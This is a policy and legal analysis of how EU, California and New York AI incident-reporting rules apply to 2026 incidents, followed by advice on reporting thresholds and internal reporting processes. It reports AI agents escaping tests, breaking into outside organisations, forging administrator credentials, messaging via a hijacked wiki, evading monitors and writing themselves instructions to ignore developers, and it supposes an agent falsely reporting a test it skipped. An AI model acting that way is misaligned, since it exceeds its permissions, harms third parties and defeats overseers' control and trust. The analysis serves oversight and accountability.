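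OpenAI could answer that the test agents' misuse of an internal service looked like an engineering fault and harmed nobody outside the company. It says that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen activity on it in May. OpenAI therefore knew in May that its agents were evading restrictions if every employee's knowledge counts, but learned this only in July if the response leaders' knowledge alone counts.

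### Anthropic's three intrusions, and Google's

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six problematic ones across three incidents. In each incident, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

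The earliest incident happened in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, suspended its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. It told the affected organisations and its evaluation partner on 27 July.

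Anthropic had held the evidence of the April incident for about three months, but no EU or state reporting deadline starts from when a company should have known. The Code's five-day deadline most naturally runs from the review, so it ended on 28 or 29 July, depending on whether the count starts on 23 or 24 July. The Commission official's remark shows only that Anthropic gave notice before 30 July, so the notice may have been on time or a day or two late. It is also unclear whether the notice was a formal incident report. A phone call or a meeting could have "informed" the Commission without supplying the seven items that the Code requires at the start.

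According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google disclosed later, on 18 September, that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, using credentials it believed were within the test's scope. Huxiu's *当"未发布AI模型"进入法律视野* (2026) also mentions a test in which Muse Spark, a Meta model, broke through to an outside system. As a signatory of the Code, Google would have had five days to report a serious breach, while Meta would only have had to avoid undue delay.

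### The German wiki and RubyGems

OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring, wrote about 18,000 posts, and used the site to message one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, but Reuters had established that the company's leadership knew about it weeks earlier.

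The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed to Reuters that OpenAI had submitted an incident report on the wiki. He would not say when, but said that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take.

Euractiv, however, wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. In support, it linked to its own earlier article about the Commission's "tick-box" warning, which appears to be the Regnier remark that Reuters quoted. The Reuters version is more convincing because a named official confirmed the filing. Both may have been right at different times, if OpenAI filed after Euractiv first asked.

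The undisclosed date matters because "weeks" is longer than the Code's limit for reporting a security breach and may be longer than its limit for most other harm. If OpenAI's leaders learned of the takeover in mid-August, for example, a five-day deadline would have passed well before 5 September, and a report filed only after the researchers went public would have been late.

But it is unclear which deadline, if any, applied. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49) clearly fits. The owner's loss of a dormant website could count as harm to property, but probably not as serious harm. Under the AI Office's reading, a serious cybersecurity breach is enough, but if the wiki let anyone edit its pages, the agents may not have needed unauthorised access. OpenAI may have reported the case because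 it was unsure, or because the story was already public.

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages. On 11 September, independent researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

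If OpenAI's account is correct, it had nothing to report, because retrieving public information harms nobody. A failed attempt, as the researchers' account has it, would be a near miss, which the Code covers only as background to a serious incident. OpenAI's silence would be hard to defend only if the agents had got in. The company would then have to explain when it first saw the evidence, since the events happened four months before the researchers described them.

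Euractiv infers from the lack of a report on RubyGems that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. OpenAI's report on the wiki weakens that inference, because a company that read the term narrowly would be unlikely to report an event that hurt nobody. OpenAI accepted that its agents had taken over the wiki but disputed what they had done at RubyGems, which may be a simpler explanation for why it reported only the first.

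Outsiders revealed both cases, although the reporting rules are based on the assumption that the developer will notice first. GovAI observes that the public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, AI companies, the companies the agents breached and government evaluators. On 16 September, OpenAI responded with an internal framework intended to speed up its reporting and disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour.

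### Whether the AI Act covered the break-ins

A company can report an incident without accepting that the law required it to. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that the law may not have required OpenAI's report. Lawyers disagree on whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes during testing, a question that the summer's events made more urgent. They also disagree on whether a break-in that leads to none of the four listed outcomes is a serious incident, which depends on how much weight the Commission's guidelines carry.

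The sceptics rely mainly on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes from this exemption that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty. OpenAI was testing the models, and the one that did most of the damage was never on the market.

Huxiu's argument from the Act's definitions does not depend on the exemption. Only a "provider" has to report, and a company becomes one by placing a model on the EU market under its own name. If a company never offers a model there, nobody has a duty to report what that model does.

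There are three replies, and they do not all cover the same models.

The simplest concerns GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, stresses that Sol has been released in Europe and that its provider must report serious incidents. Article 2(8) exempts testing only *before* a model reaches the market, so it does not cover a test of a model already on sale. OpenAI might answer that the tested version had fewer safeguards than the product and was in effect a different, unreleased model. The Commission would probably reject that, because its guidelines treat later development as part of the same model's lifecycle.

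Sol did less of the damage than the other model. If the reporting duty covers only Sol, OpenAI had to report a breach in which Sol agents repeated one attack and exposed some private evaluation data. It is debatable whether that alone was serious. But the two models' agents contributed to a single intrusion, and the Code's test is only whether the involvement of a signatory's model led to the breach, even if another model did more harm.

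Another reply relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), which says that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the sentence applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test, and that the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wants the Commission to clarify this. The Act's definition of real-world testing weakens the reply. It describes a temporary trial outside a laboratory, carried out to gather data and check that a system conforms to the Act, and OpenAI was not trying to gather data at Hugging Face. Still, it would be strange if a company that planned a careful real-world trial had to follow the Act, while one that caused an uncontrolled trial by accident did not.

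The broadest reply is that a model can fall under the Act even if it is never released to the public. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover what they keep in-house. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this view. Under it, a company's purely internal use of its own model should be exempt from the rules for models only if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A break-in that exposes private data may well affect someone's rights, and testing that helps a company secure its next product is arguably essential to that product.

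This argument has a weakness, because a recital helps interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles do not contain. Recital 97 also explains when internal use counts as placing a model on the market, and it is odd to say that a company placed a research prototype on the market at the moment the prototype escaped.

The argument from Sol leads to the same distinction that Bastians and Herbosch draw between the Hugging Face incident and future ones. The argument applies to the July incident because a product on sale took part, but it would not apply to an otherwise identical break-in by an unreleased model alone. A developer could then avoid the reporting duty by running its most dangerous tests only on unreleased models, which are often its most capable. The AI Office therefore has a reasonable case on the Hugging Face incident and on any Anthropic incident in which the model was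 already on sale, but a much weaker one on incidents that involve only a research model.

### Why California required no report

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had tested the event against each part of the state's definition of a reportable incident in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They concluded that only the category for a model's deception of its developer could apply, because there were no injuries and the damage was limited.

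Arnold and Llerena found each part of that category uncertain. The models had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but the public information did not show whether they had tried to hide it, and a model that uses every available means to finish a task is not necessarily deceiving anyone. They thought the exception for evaluations probably did not apply, since this was a test of hacking skills. The hardest part to satisfy was "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the break-in had caused limited financial damage and no injuries, which they considered far short of mass casualties.

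OpenAI's August report adds that the agents forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services, presenting a false identity to their developer's own access controls. That is closer to deception than using access that had been left open. But the category also requires deception "against the frontier developer", and OpenAI could argue that fooling software is different from fooling the people who run it.

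The August report is also relevant to whether the risk had increased. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The break-in was also an unsupervised cyberattack, so it met SB 53's definition of a catastrophe in everything but scale. The state could reasonably have concluded from OpenAI's description that the company had learned its models were more dangerous than it thought. OpenAI could reply that the models had fewer safeguards than its products, that it has since locked the research model away, and that stealing test answers is very different from causing a billion dollars of damage.

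California's conclusion is therefore defensible, but a stricter regulator could have reached the opposite one from the same words.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says leaving out the break-in was a mistake and Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted the original draft. Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 1047 would have required a report to the Attorney General within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, without a user's request, and demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

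Wiener is right that this test would have fitted the break-in better, because it did not require deception and nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. SB 1047 would therefore have made a report more likely. A report would still not have been certain, because the test also had a condition about increased risk, and OpenAI could have made much the same argument that a theft of test answers is far from a catastrophe.

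### Investigations and a lawsuit

The AI Office first used its new powers across the industry, sending requests for information in August about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

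The AI Office made its requests about the summer's break-ins in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not name the recipients.

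The Commission also asked whether the agents had breached any organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The definition of a serious incident does not require a victim in Europe, but having one would make it easier to show an infringement of EU rights and would give a national authority a reason to receive the report.

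On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would be a different charge from late reporting. A provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not anything goes wrong, so the Commission would not have to show that a break-in was a "serious incident". It would still have to show that the Act applied to the test, because Article 2(8), if it covered the test, would remove both the duty to assess risks and the duty to report.

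The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct before 2 August, when its power to fine began, even though the duties already applied. The break-in at Hugging Face and both companies' public disclosures came before that date. But if OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki in August and still had not reported it, that delay continued after the Commission gained the power to fine.

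The requests for information have a stronger legal basis. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU, so the office can ask how they control risks from those models, whatever a court decides about unreleased ones.

After the incidents, California's Attorney General issued a subpoena and, in November, filed a lawsuit. SB 53's rules on misleading statements and on following a published safety framework apply whether or not an event meets the reporting threshold. For example, if a company promised in its framework that test agents would have no internet access but knew that they did, the state could pursue the broken promise without proving that a critical safety incident had occurred. California also has general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which do not use SB 53's definitions.

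### What New York's law would have required

New York's law did not apply to any of these events. Had the amended version been in force, it probably would not have required a report for Hugging Face, because it defines a critical safety incident the same way California's law does. As in California, there is a serious argument that the deception provision would have required one.

Under New York's deadline, a developer in OpenAI's position would have had much less time to settle that argument. OpenAI discovered the agents' activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. If the facts it had by then supported a reasonable belief that the models had deceived their developer and demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, its report would have been due by 22 or 23 July. California's deadline on the same facts would have fallen in early August. OpenAI did not publish its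 full account until 26 August, so New York would have required it to classify the incident long before it understood why the agents behaved as they did.

Such a report might have added little information, since OpenAI's public post of 21 July already contained more than the short answers that New York requires. Filing would have mattered mainly for legal reasons, because the DFS office could have passed the report to the Attorney General.

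The model must also have been developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. GPT-5.6 Sol would meet this condition because New Yorkers could use it. It is less clear whether the research model would. It probably exceeded the computing threshold, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to Sol, but it was never for sale, so the state would have to show that staff developed or ran part of it in New York. The state could also argue that the model "operated" there when its agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York. That argument is weaker because the company's servers may be elsewhere.

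The case for a New York report is even weaker for Anthropic's intrusions. Mexico Business News writes that Claude mistook the real systems for legitimate parts of the exercise, which is not obviously an attempt to deceive its developer. Google's description of the Gemini incident also gives no clear sign of deception. The case for a report would be stronger if the transcripts showed that a model realised its targets were real and concealed this.

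The wiki case is harder to judge than its lack of damage suggests. A developer may not be watching the outside website where its agents exchange messages, so those exchanges could subvert its monitoring. But the posts were public, and using an unexpected channel is not in itself a deceptive technique. The state would need evidence that the agents chose the wiki to avoid detection, and evidence of increased catastrophic risk. A report on the RubyGems incident would be very unlikely, because even the researchers' version describes an attack on someone else's system and no deception of OpenAI.

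The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 might well have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, whether or not the agents deceived anyone. It applied when a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This test fitted the year's best-known incident most closely, but New York replaced it with California's definition in March 2026, four months before the break-in.

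The table gives the position in early December 2026. Entries marked with an asterisk are analysis, not decisions by an authority.

| Event | EU outcome | California outcome | Likely New York outcome* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI reported it; Commission is assessing replies to its questions | State said it fell below SB 53's threshold | Probably no report, but the deception category is arguable |
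| Claude models access three organisations | Anthropic reportedly informed the Commission; Commission is assessing replies to its questions | Probably below the threshold* | Probably no report |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | OpenAI filed a report; Commission would not give the date | Probably below the threshold* | Probably no report, unless the agents used the site to deceive OpenAI |
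| OpenAI agents use or attack RubyGems | No formal report by 18 September; AI Office in contact with OpenAI | Below the threshold* | No report |

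## Reporting too much and reporting too little

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' takeover of a German wiki, although Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that the event fell below the Act's threshold. Whether such a report is a sensible precaution or a waste of the office's time depends on how burdensome a needless report is and how bad it would be to miss a necessary one.

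### Three ways to overreport

Overreporting means sending an authority a report that its law does not require. A company can do this in three ways:

- *Filing below every threshold.* An agent breaks out of a sealed test environment, finds nothing it can use and stops. The event meets neither the EU's severity test nor the states', but the company reports it to all three offices.
- *Filing everywhere.* A man dies after following a chatbot's medical advice. The company must report the death to the AI Office, and it sends copies to California and New York in case they want to know.
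- *Filing too early.* An alert at 02:00 shows a large file leaving the company's servers. The company reports a theft of weights at 03:00, and at breakfast an engineer recognises the file as a scheduled backup.

An early report can be justified even if it is incomplete or turns out to be wrong. Under the Code, reasonable suspicion is enough, and under Measure 9.2, as reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories are to record in the report whatever they do not yet know. The 03:00 report was premature because the company had only an alert, which it could have checked in a few hours.

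In the EU, it is hard to tell where overreporting begins. The European Commission points out in its draft guidance on high-risk systems that the AI Act only requires serious incidents to be reported. But according to DLA Piper, companies have criticised the vague terms in the definition of a serious incident because they make it difficult to build a reporting process. A company that can't tell which incidents are serious will tend to report some that aren't.

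### The case for filing broadly

All three laws let authorities fine a large developer for a missed report, and none of them penalises an accurate report that wasn't needed. Filing promptly also avoids arguments about when the deadline started. If a company reports within 72 hours of the first suspicious log entry, New York can hardly claim that the clock started earlier.

The better argument is about safety, because a developer often sees the cause of a disaster but not its effect. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the examples of stolen model weights and a model that helps someone with a weapon. In both cases, any harm would occur outside the developer's systems. The paper would justify raising the alarm before anyone is hurt if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both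 the danger and its result.

A theft of weights by a hostile group could easily meet those conditions. Yet California and New York require no report until the theft leads to an injury, which the developer may learn about from the news. A developer that tells the states on the first day reports more than the law requires, but it gives them the early warning that prompt reporting is meant to provide.

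An authority can also notice patterns across companies that no single company can see. Suppose agents at three developers escape through the same flaw in a popular testing tool. None of the escapes does any harm, so each company might treat its own as a minor engineering problem. An office that received all three reports could warn everyone else who uses the tool. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, adds that existing regulators may already have the power to address risks that such reports uncover. For example, a medical regulator wouldn't need a new AI law to act on a pattern of dangerous dosage advice.

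### The case for filing narrowly

Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists two challenges anticipated in the California study: defining adverse events and giving governments enough resources to monitor reports. More reports also do not guarantee more investigation. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A hurried report might therefore remain the state's only account of an event.

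Needless reports to the states also create a legal problem. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack requires a report to include "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". A company that doesn't believe the event qualifies can't honestly give any. Under the deception category, it would have to write that its model had demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could later quote that sentence, and the no-admission clause in the EU's Code would do little to protect the company in a California court.

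The company could instead write that the event does not qualify and that it is reporting as a precaution. That is honest, but it weakens the company's claim to confidentiality. The exemption from public-records requests covers reports of critical safety incidents, and a journalist could argue that it does not cover a report in which the company denies that such an incident occurred.

More immediately, early filing can slow the response to an incident. In the first hours of a break-in, the only people who understand what happened are usually the engineers trying to stop it. If five of them are revoking passwords an AI agent stole, and the company pulls two away to help lawyers draft three reports, the agent may keep its access for longer. This objection is much weaker a week later, when someone else can write the report from the engineers' notes.

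### A rule for doubtful cases

When a company is unsure whether it must report, it can compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an authority or a court would later conclude that a report was due. Let *f* be the loss from a needless report and *m* the loss from a missed one.

If the company files, it has made a mistake only if no report was due. The chance of that is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *f*. If it doesn't file, the expected cost is *p* × *m*. The work of preparing a report that was due does not count as a cost of filing, because the company owed that work anyway. Filing is therefore cheaper when

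(1 − *p*) × *f* < *p* × *m*, which is the same as *p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*).

If a missed report is nine times as bad as a needless one, for example, the company should file whenever the chance that a report is required exceeds 10 percent.

The two events below and their costs are invented. In the first, an agent enters an outside company's servers and copies source code, and the developer is unsure whether the AI Office would consider this a serious cybersecurity breach. In the second, a coding agent used inside the developer's company claims to have run a test that it skipped, and the developer is unsure whether California would consider this a critical safety incident. The cost of a needless report is higher in California because of the problem with the "reasons" field.

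| | Break-in, report to the AI Office | False test result, report to California |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a report is due (*p*) | 40% | 0.5% |
| Cost of a needless report (*f*) | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of a missed report (*m*) | $2 million | $1 million |
| File if the chance exceeds | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Expected cost of filing | $30,000 | $99,500 |
| Expected cost of not filing | $800,000 | $5,000 |
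| Cheaper choice | File | Do not file |

Nobody can estimate these costs precisely, but in both cases the estimates could be badly wrong without changing the answer. Not reporting the break-in would be cheaper only if a needless report cost more than $1.3 million. The chance that the false test result is reportable would have to be about eighteen times higher before the company should report it.

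The company should do the calculation separately for each authority, which is the main way to avoid filing with all of them. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold, so the chance that this smaller break-in is reportable there might be 2 percent. Using the California costs in the table, the company should report it to the EU but not to California. Evidence that the agent had hidden the break-in from its developer could mean that the company should report it to California too.

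The rule is only for genuine doubt about whether a report is required, not for deciding whether to obey a known duty. A frontier developer with modest revenue faces no civil penalty in either state for a missed report. If it puts the cost of a missed report at $50,000 in lost trust and the cost of a needless one at $100,000, it would report under the rule only if the chance that a report is required were above 67 percent. But New York requires a report as soon as the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, whatever the report costs.

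The chance also changes as the company investigates. After a few hours with the server logs, the company might find that the 40 percent break-in was harmless, or that it was plainly serious. If the deadline leaves time, it is usually better to check before deciding whether to file.

The rule's most important omission is harm to people outside the company. When thieves steal a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the chance that a report is due in California is close to zero, so a company following the rule would stay silent when a warning could do the most good. A company that cares about people outside it should count the harm a warning might prevent as a reason against silence, whether or not the law requires a report.

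The calculation also leaves out the authority's time, which barely matters for a single report. If reading the break-in report costs the AI Office $1,000, adding that to the company's own costs raises the threshold from 2.4 to 2.5 percent. But when many companies follow the same advice about many events, the authority takes longer to reach the serious reports.

### Tens of thousands of events

There are already far too many events to report individually. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from test environments, hijacked websites and tried to avoid monitors. Mills's unnamed sources said that the total could grow well beyond that.

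Suppose the companies had sent 20,000 of these to the AI Office and an official spent one working day on each. The office has 72 people working on compliance and AI safety, so each would need about 278 working days to get through their share. That is more than a year's work, even if they did nothing else.

An AI model could do the first reading much faster, but rare events are hard to pick out even with a good filter. If 20 of the 20,000 reports were serious, a filter that caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the rest would pass on about 418 reports. Only 18 of them would be serious, and the other two serious reports would go unread.

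Most of the incidents are not known to have caused any harm, and the total includes failed attempts. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. In one set of Anthropic's experiments, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs, but it had been given tasks it could not complete without escaping. An attempt that is contained leads to none of the EU's four outcomes. In California and New York, the exception for evaluations may cover any deception involved. Reporting each of these would be overreporting on a huge scale.

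The figure also depends on how one counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. OpenAI had to answer that question in September, when an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself in its summaries of earlier work, including to ignore messages from developers. The company found 27 such summaries and disclosed them as one of six incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Tens of thousands of events might similarly be instances of a few hundred kinds of failure.

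None of this is a reason to report as little as possible. In late September, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that the company's agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and had breached an Australian government website. The images may well have been personal data, and if so, the leak could infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights. Officials are more likely to notice a case like that among fifty carefully chosen reports than among 20,000 reports of failed escapes.

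### Evidence from data breaches and stock markets

Companies have faced the same choice for years under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authorities of a personal-data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. DLA Piper (2025) counted an average of 363 notices a day in the year to January 2025, up from 335 the year before. The firm thought growth was slow because companies had become warier of notifying, since a notice can lead to an investigation, a fine or claims for compensation.

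A year later, the number of notices had risen despite any such wariness. DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026) put the increase at 22 percent, to 443 notices a day, or about 162,000 a year. Neither survey figure shows how many notices were unnecessary. The rise could reflect more caution among companies, more attacks, or both.

The European Commission has proposed to require fewer notices, in a reform separate from the AI amendments of July 2026. Companies would have to notify the authorities only of breaches likely to create a *high* risk, within 96 hours. Slaughter and May's *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR* says the aim is to reduce administrative work for companies and the authorities. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* calls the existing threshold "a relatively low bar". The law firm King & Spalding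 objects that regulators would see a much narrower range of breaches. The change was still a proposal on 20 August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026).

The GDPR is a good guide to incentives under the AI rules, because it combines a short deadline with the risk that a report will be used against the company that files it. But the number of GDPR reports is a poor basis for predicting the number of AI reports, because the GDPR binds almost every organisation that handles personal data in Europe, while the AI duties bind a small number of developers. The states' severity test is also far harder to meet than the GDPR's test of a risk to somebody's rights. Experience with the GDPR's low threshold is still relevant, because after eight years the Commission wants to raise it.

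US securities law offers a closer parallel to filing too early. Since December 2023, most companies listed on US stock exchanges have had four business days to disclose a cyberattack after determining that it is material, which roughly means important to a reasonable investor. They disclose it on a public form, the 8-K, under its own heading, Item 1.05.

Some companies used the heading before they had decided whether the attack was material. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers had read the emails of senior staff. It wrote that the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it did not yet know whether its finances would suffer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise filed a similar notice a few days later. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who then led the division of the Securities and Exchange Commission that oversees company disclosures, asked companies to report attacks they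 had not found to be material under Item 8.01, a general heading for other events. He worried that investors would otherwise confuse minor attacks with material ones.

Gerding asked companies to label what they disclosed, not to stop disclosing early. Labeling would work for AI incidents too, since a California official could otherwise easily confuse a precautionary report with a mandatory one. The comparison is weaker on motives and timing. An 8-K is public and can move a share price within minutes, whereas incident reports to the AI Office and the states are largely confidential. The four days for an 8-K also start only when the company reaches its own conclusion, while New York's 72 hours can start before then.

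### Voluntary and batched reports

A company can send information voluntarily, combine many events in one document, or do both, instead of formally reporting every event or staying silent about everything below the threshold. This works only if the authority has a way to handle what it receives. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) name triage of incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, so they see triage as a way to use more information rather than an excuse to collect less. One member of the writing group, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES.

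The Code allows a developer to cover several serious incidents in one report, but only if they are similar. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that a fault in its model has exposed one customer's medical history, and learns of two more cases on 5 and 12 March. One report can cover all three if it arrives by 16 March, 15 days after the first discovery. California and New York have no similar provision, so a company with several related critical safety incidents should assume that each needs its own report, even if most of the text is the same.

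For events below the threshold, numbers are often more useful than individual reports. If a developer made 200,000 test runs and its model tried to escape in 1.5 percent of them, individual reports would have to describe 3,000 attempts. One line in a quarterly table could give the number of runs, attempts and successes. If the next model tried in 4 percent of comparable runs, an official would see the increase at once in the table but would find it almost impossible to spot in separate reports. Large frontier developers could attach a table like this to the risk summaries they already send to the states.

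Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds, and whether a regulator or another agency should run the system. American aviation shows why the choice of agency matters. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. An AI developer that voluntarily reports a near miss to the DFS office has no such protection, and the office must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General.

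OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which the company's models misbehave. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases take longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. The framework favours disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain.

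This gives researchers and other developers information that a confidential report would not. But it can't replace a legal filing, because it would come too late. Six business days always include a weekend, so they last longer than the Code's five-day limit for security breaches and much longer than New York's 72 hours. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. Any voluntary system has this weakness, since companies have the most reason to leave out embarrassing incidents.

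The drawback of batching is delay. A quarterly table works well for 3,000 escape attempts that the test environment stopped. But if another attempt succeeded and the agent still has a working password to someone else's server, the developer should deal with that one separately and at once, starting with a call to the server's owner.

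## One internal process for all three duties

When an AI agent gets into someone else's server, the same facts determine whether the developer must report it under EU, California or New York law. The developer must therefore decide how much of the work to do once and how much to repeat for each law.

### Three possible designs

A company could organise the work in one of these ways:

- *Strictest rule everywhere.* The company sends all three authorities a report on any event that any of the three laws covers, by the shortest deadline.
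- *Separate processes.* A team for each law collects its own facts, makes its own decision and files its own report.
- *One record, three decisions.* Everyone works from a single record of the facts, and a lawyer for each jurisdiction advises whether they require a report there.

If a company applies the strictest rule everywhere, nobody has to decide under pressure where a report should go. No single law is the strictest on every point, so the company would have to combine the broadest parts of each. If it applied only the EU rules, it would miss cases in which a model deceives its developer.

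A developer that applied the strictest rule to every event would file many reports that no law required. Suppose that in one year it has 12 events reportable only in the EU, three reportable only in the two states, and one reportable everywhere. It owes 13 reports to the AI Office and four to each state, or 21 in total. Under the strictest rule, it would report all 16 events to all three authorities, making 48 reports, 27 of them unnecessary. In the state reports on the 12 EU-only events, it would also have to give reasons why the events qualified, which it could not honestly do.

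Separate teams avoid most needless filings, because each knows its own law well, and one team's legal mistake does not spread to the others. But if news of an event has an independent 95 percent chance of reaching each team, all three will hear of it only about 86 percent of the time. They may also interview the same engineers on different days and record different accounts, which can easily lead to contradictory reports.

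The company can keep one record of the facts and decide separately what each law requires. Every report draws on the same dated entries, so contradictions are less likely. But an error in the record can enter all three reports, and if nobody logs an event, the company can miss all three deadlines. A single thorough record is also useful to anyone who later sues the company. The company can reduce these risks by letting any employee open a case and by keeping legal advice in a separate file.

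| Design | Missed deadlines | Needless filings | Contradictions | Works best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | Few, if it combines all three tests | Many | Few at first, but more reports to correct | A very small team, or an obvious catastrophe |
| Separate processes | More likely, because every team must hear of the event | Few | Likely | Corporate groups in which different companies bear the duties |
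| One record, three decisions | Few, unless nobody logs the event | Few | Least likely | Developers with regular doubtful cases |

One record is the best choice for most large developers, even when different companies in a group bear the legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the Code. The two companies can share a record as long as someone with authority in the Irish company approves the EU report.

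This design is also the easiest to extend. METR notes that from 1 January 2027, Illinois will have a 72-hour duty to report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. A company with a single record would need one more legal decision for Illinois, but not another investigation.

### Who does what

The process needs these people, although a small company may give one person several of the roles:

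- *Incident lead.* The lead is on call, keeps track of the deadlines, and can open a case or phone the police without asking permission.
- *Security engineer.* The engineer stops the harm, finds out which systems the model entered, and copies the logs.
- *Safety researcher.* The researcher reads the model's transcripts and judges whether it deceived the developer and whether its behaviour contradicts the latest risk assessment.
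- *Lawyers for the EU, California and New York.* Each applies one law to the shared facts. The same American lawyer can cover both states but should record two decisions, because the triggers differ.
- *Senior decision-maker and deputy.* They decide whether to file. Neither should run the product involved, and it helps if they live in different time zones.

The company also needs a rule for when senior staff can't be reached, for example because they are on a long flight. If the decision-maker and the deputy both miss an internal time limit, we recommend letting the lawyer for that jurisdiction file alone, because the company could otherwise miss the legal deadline.

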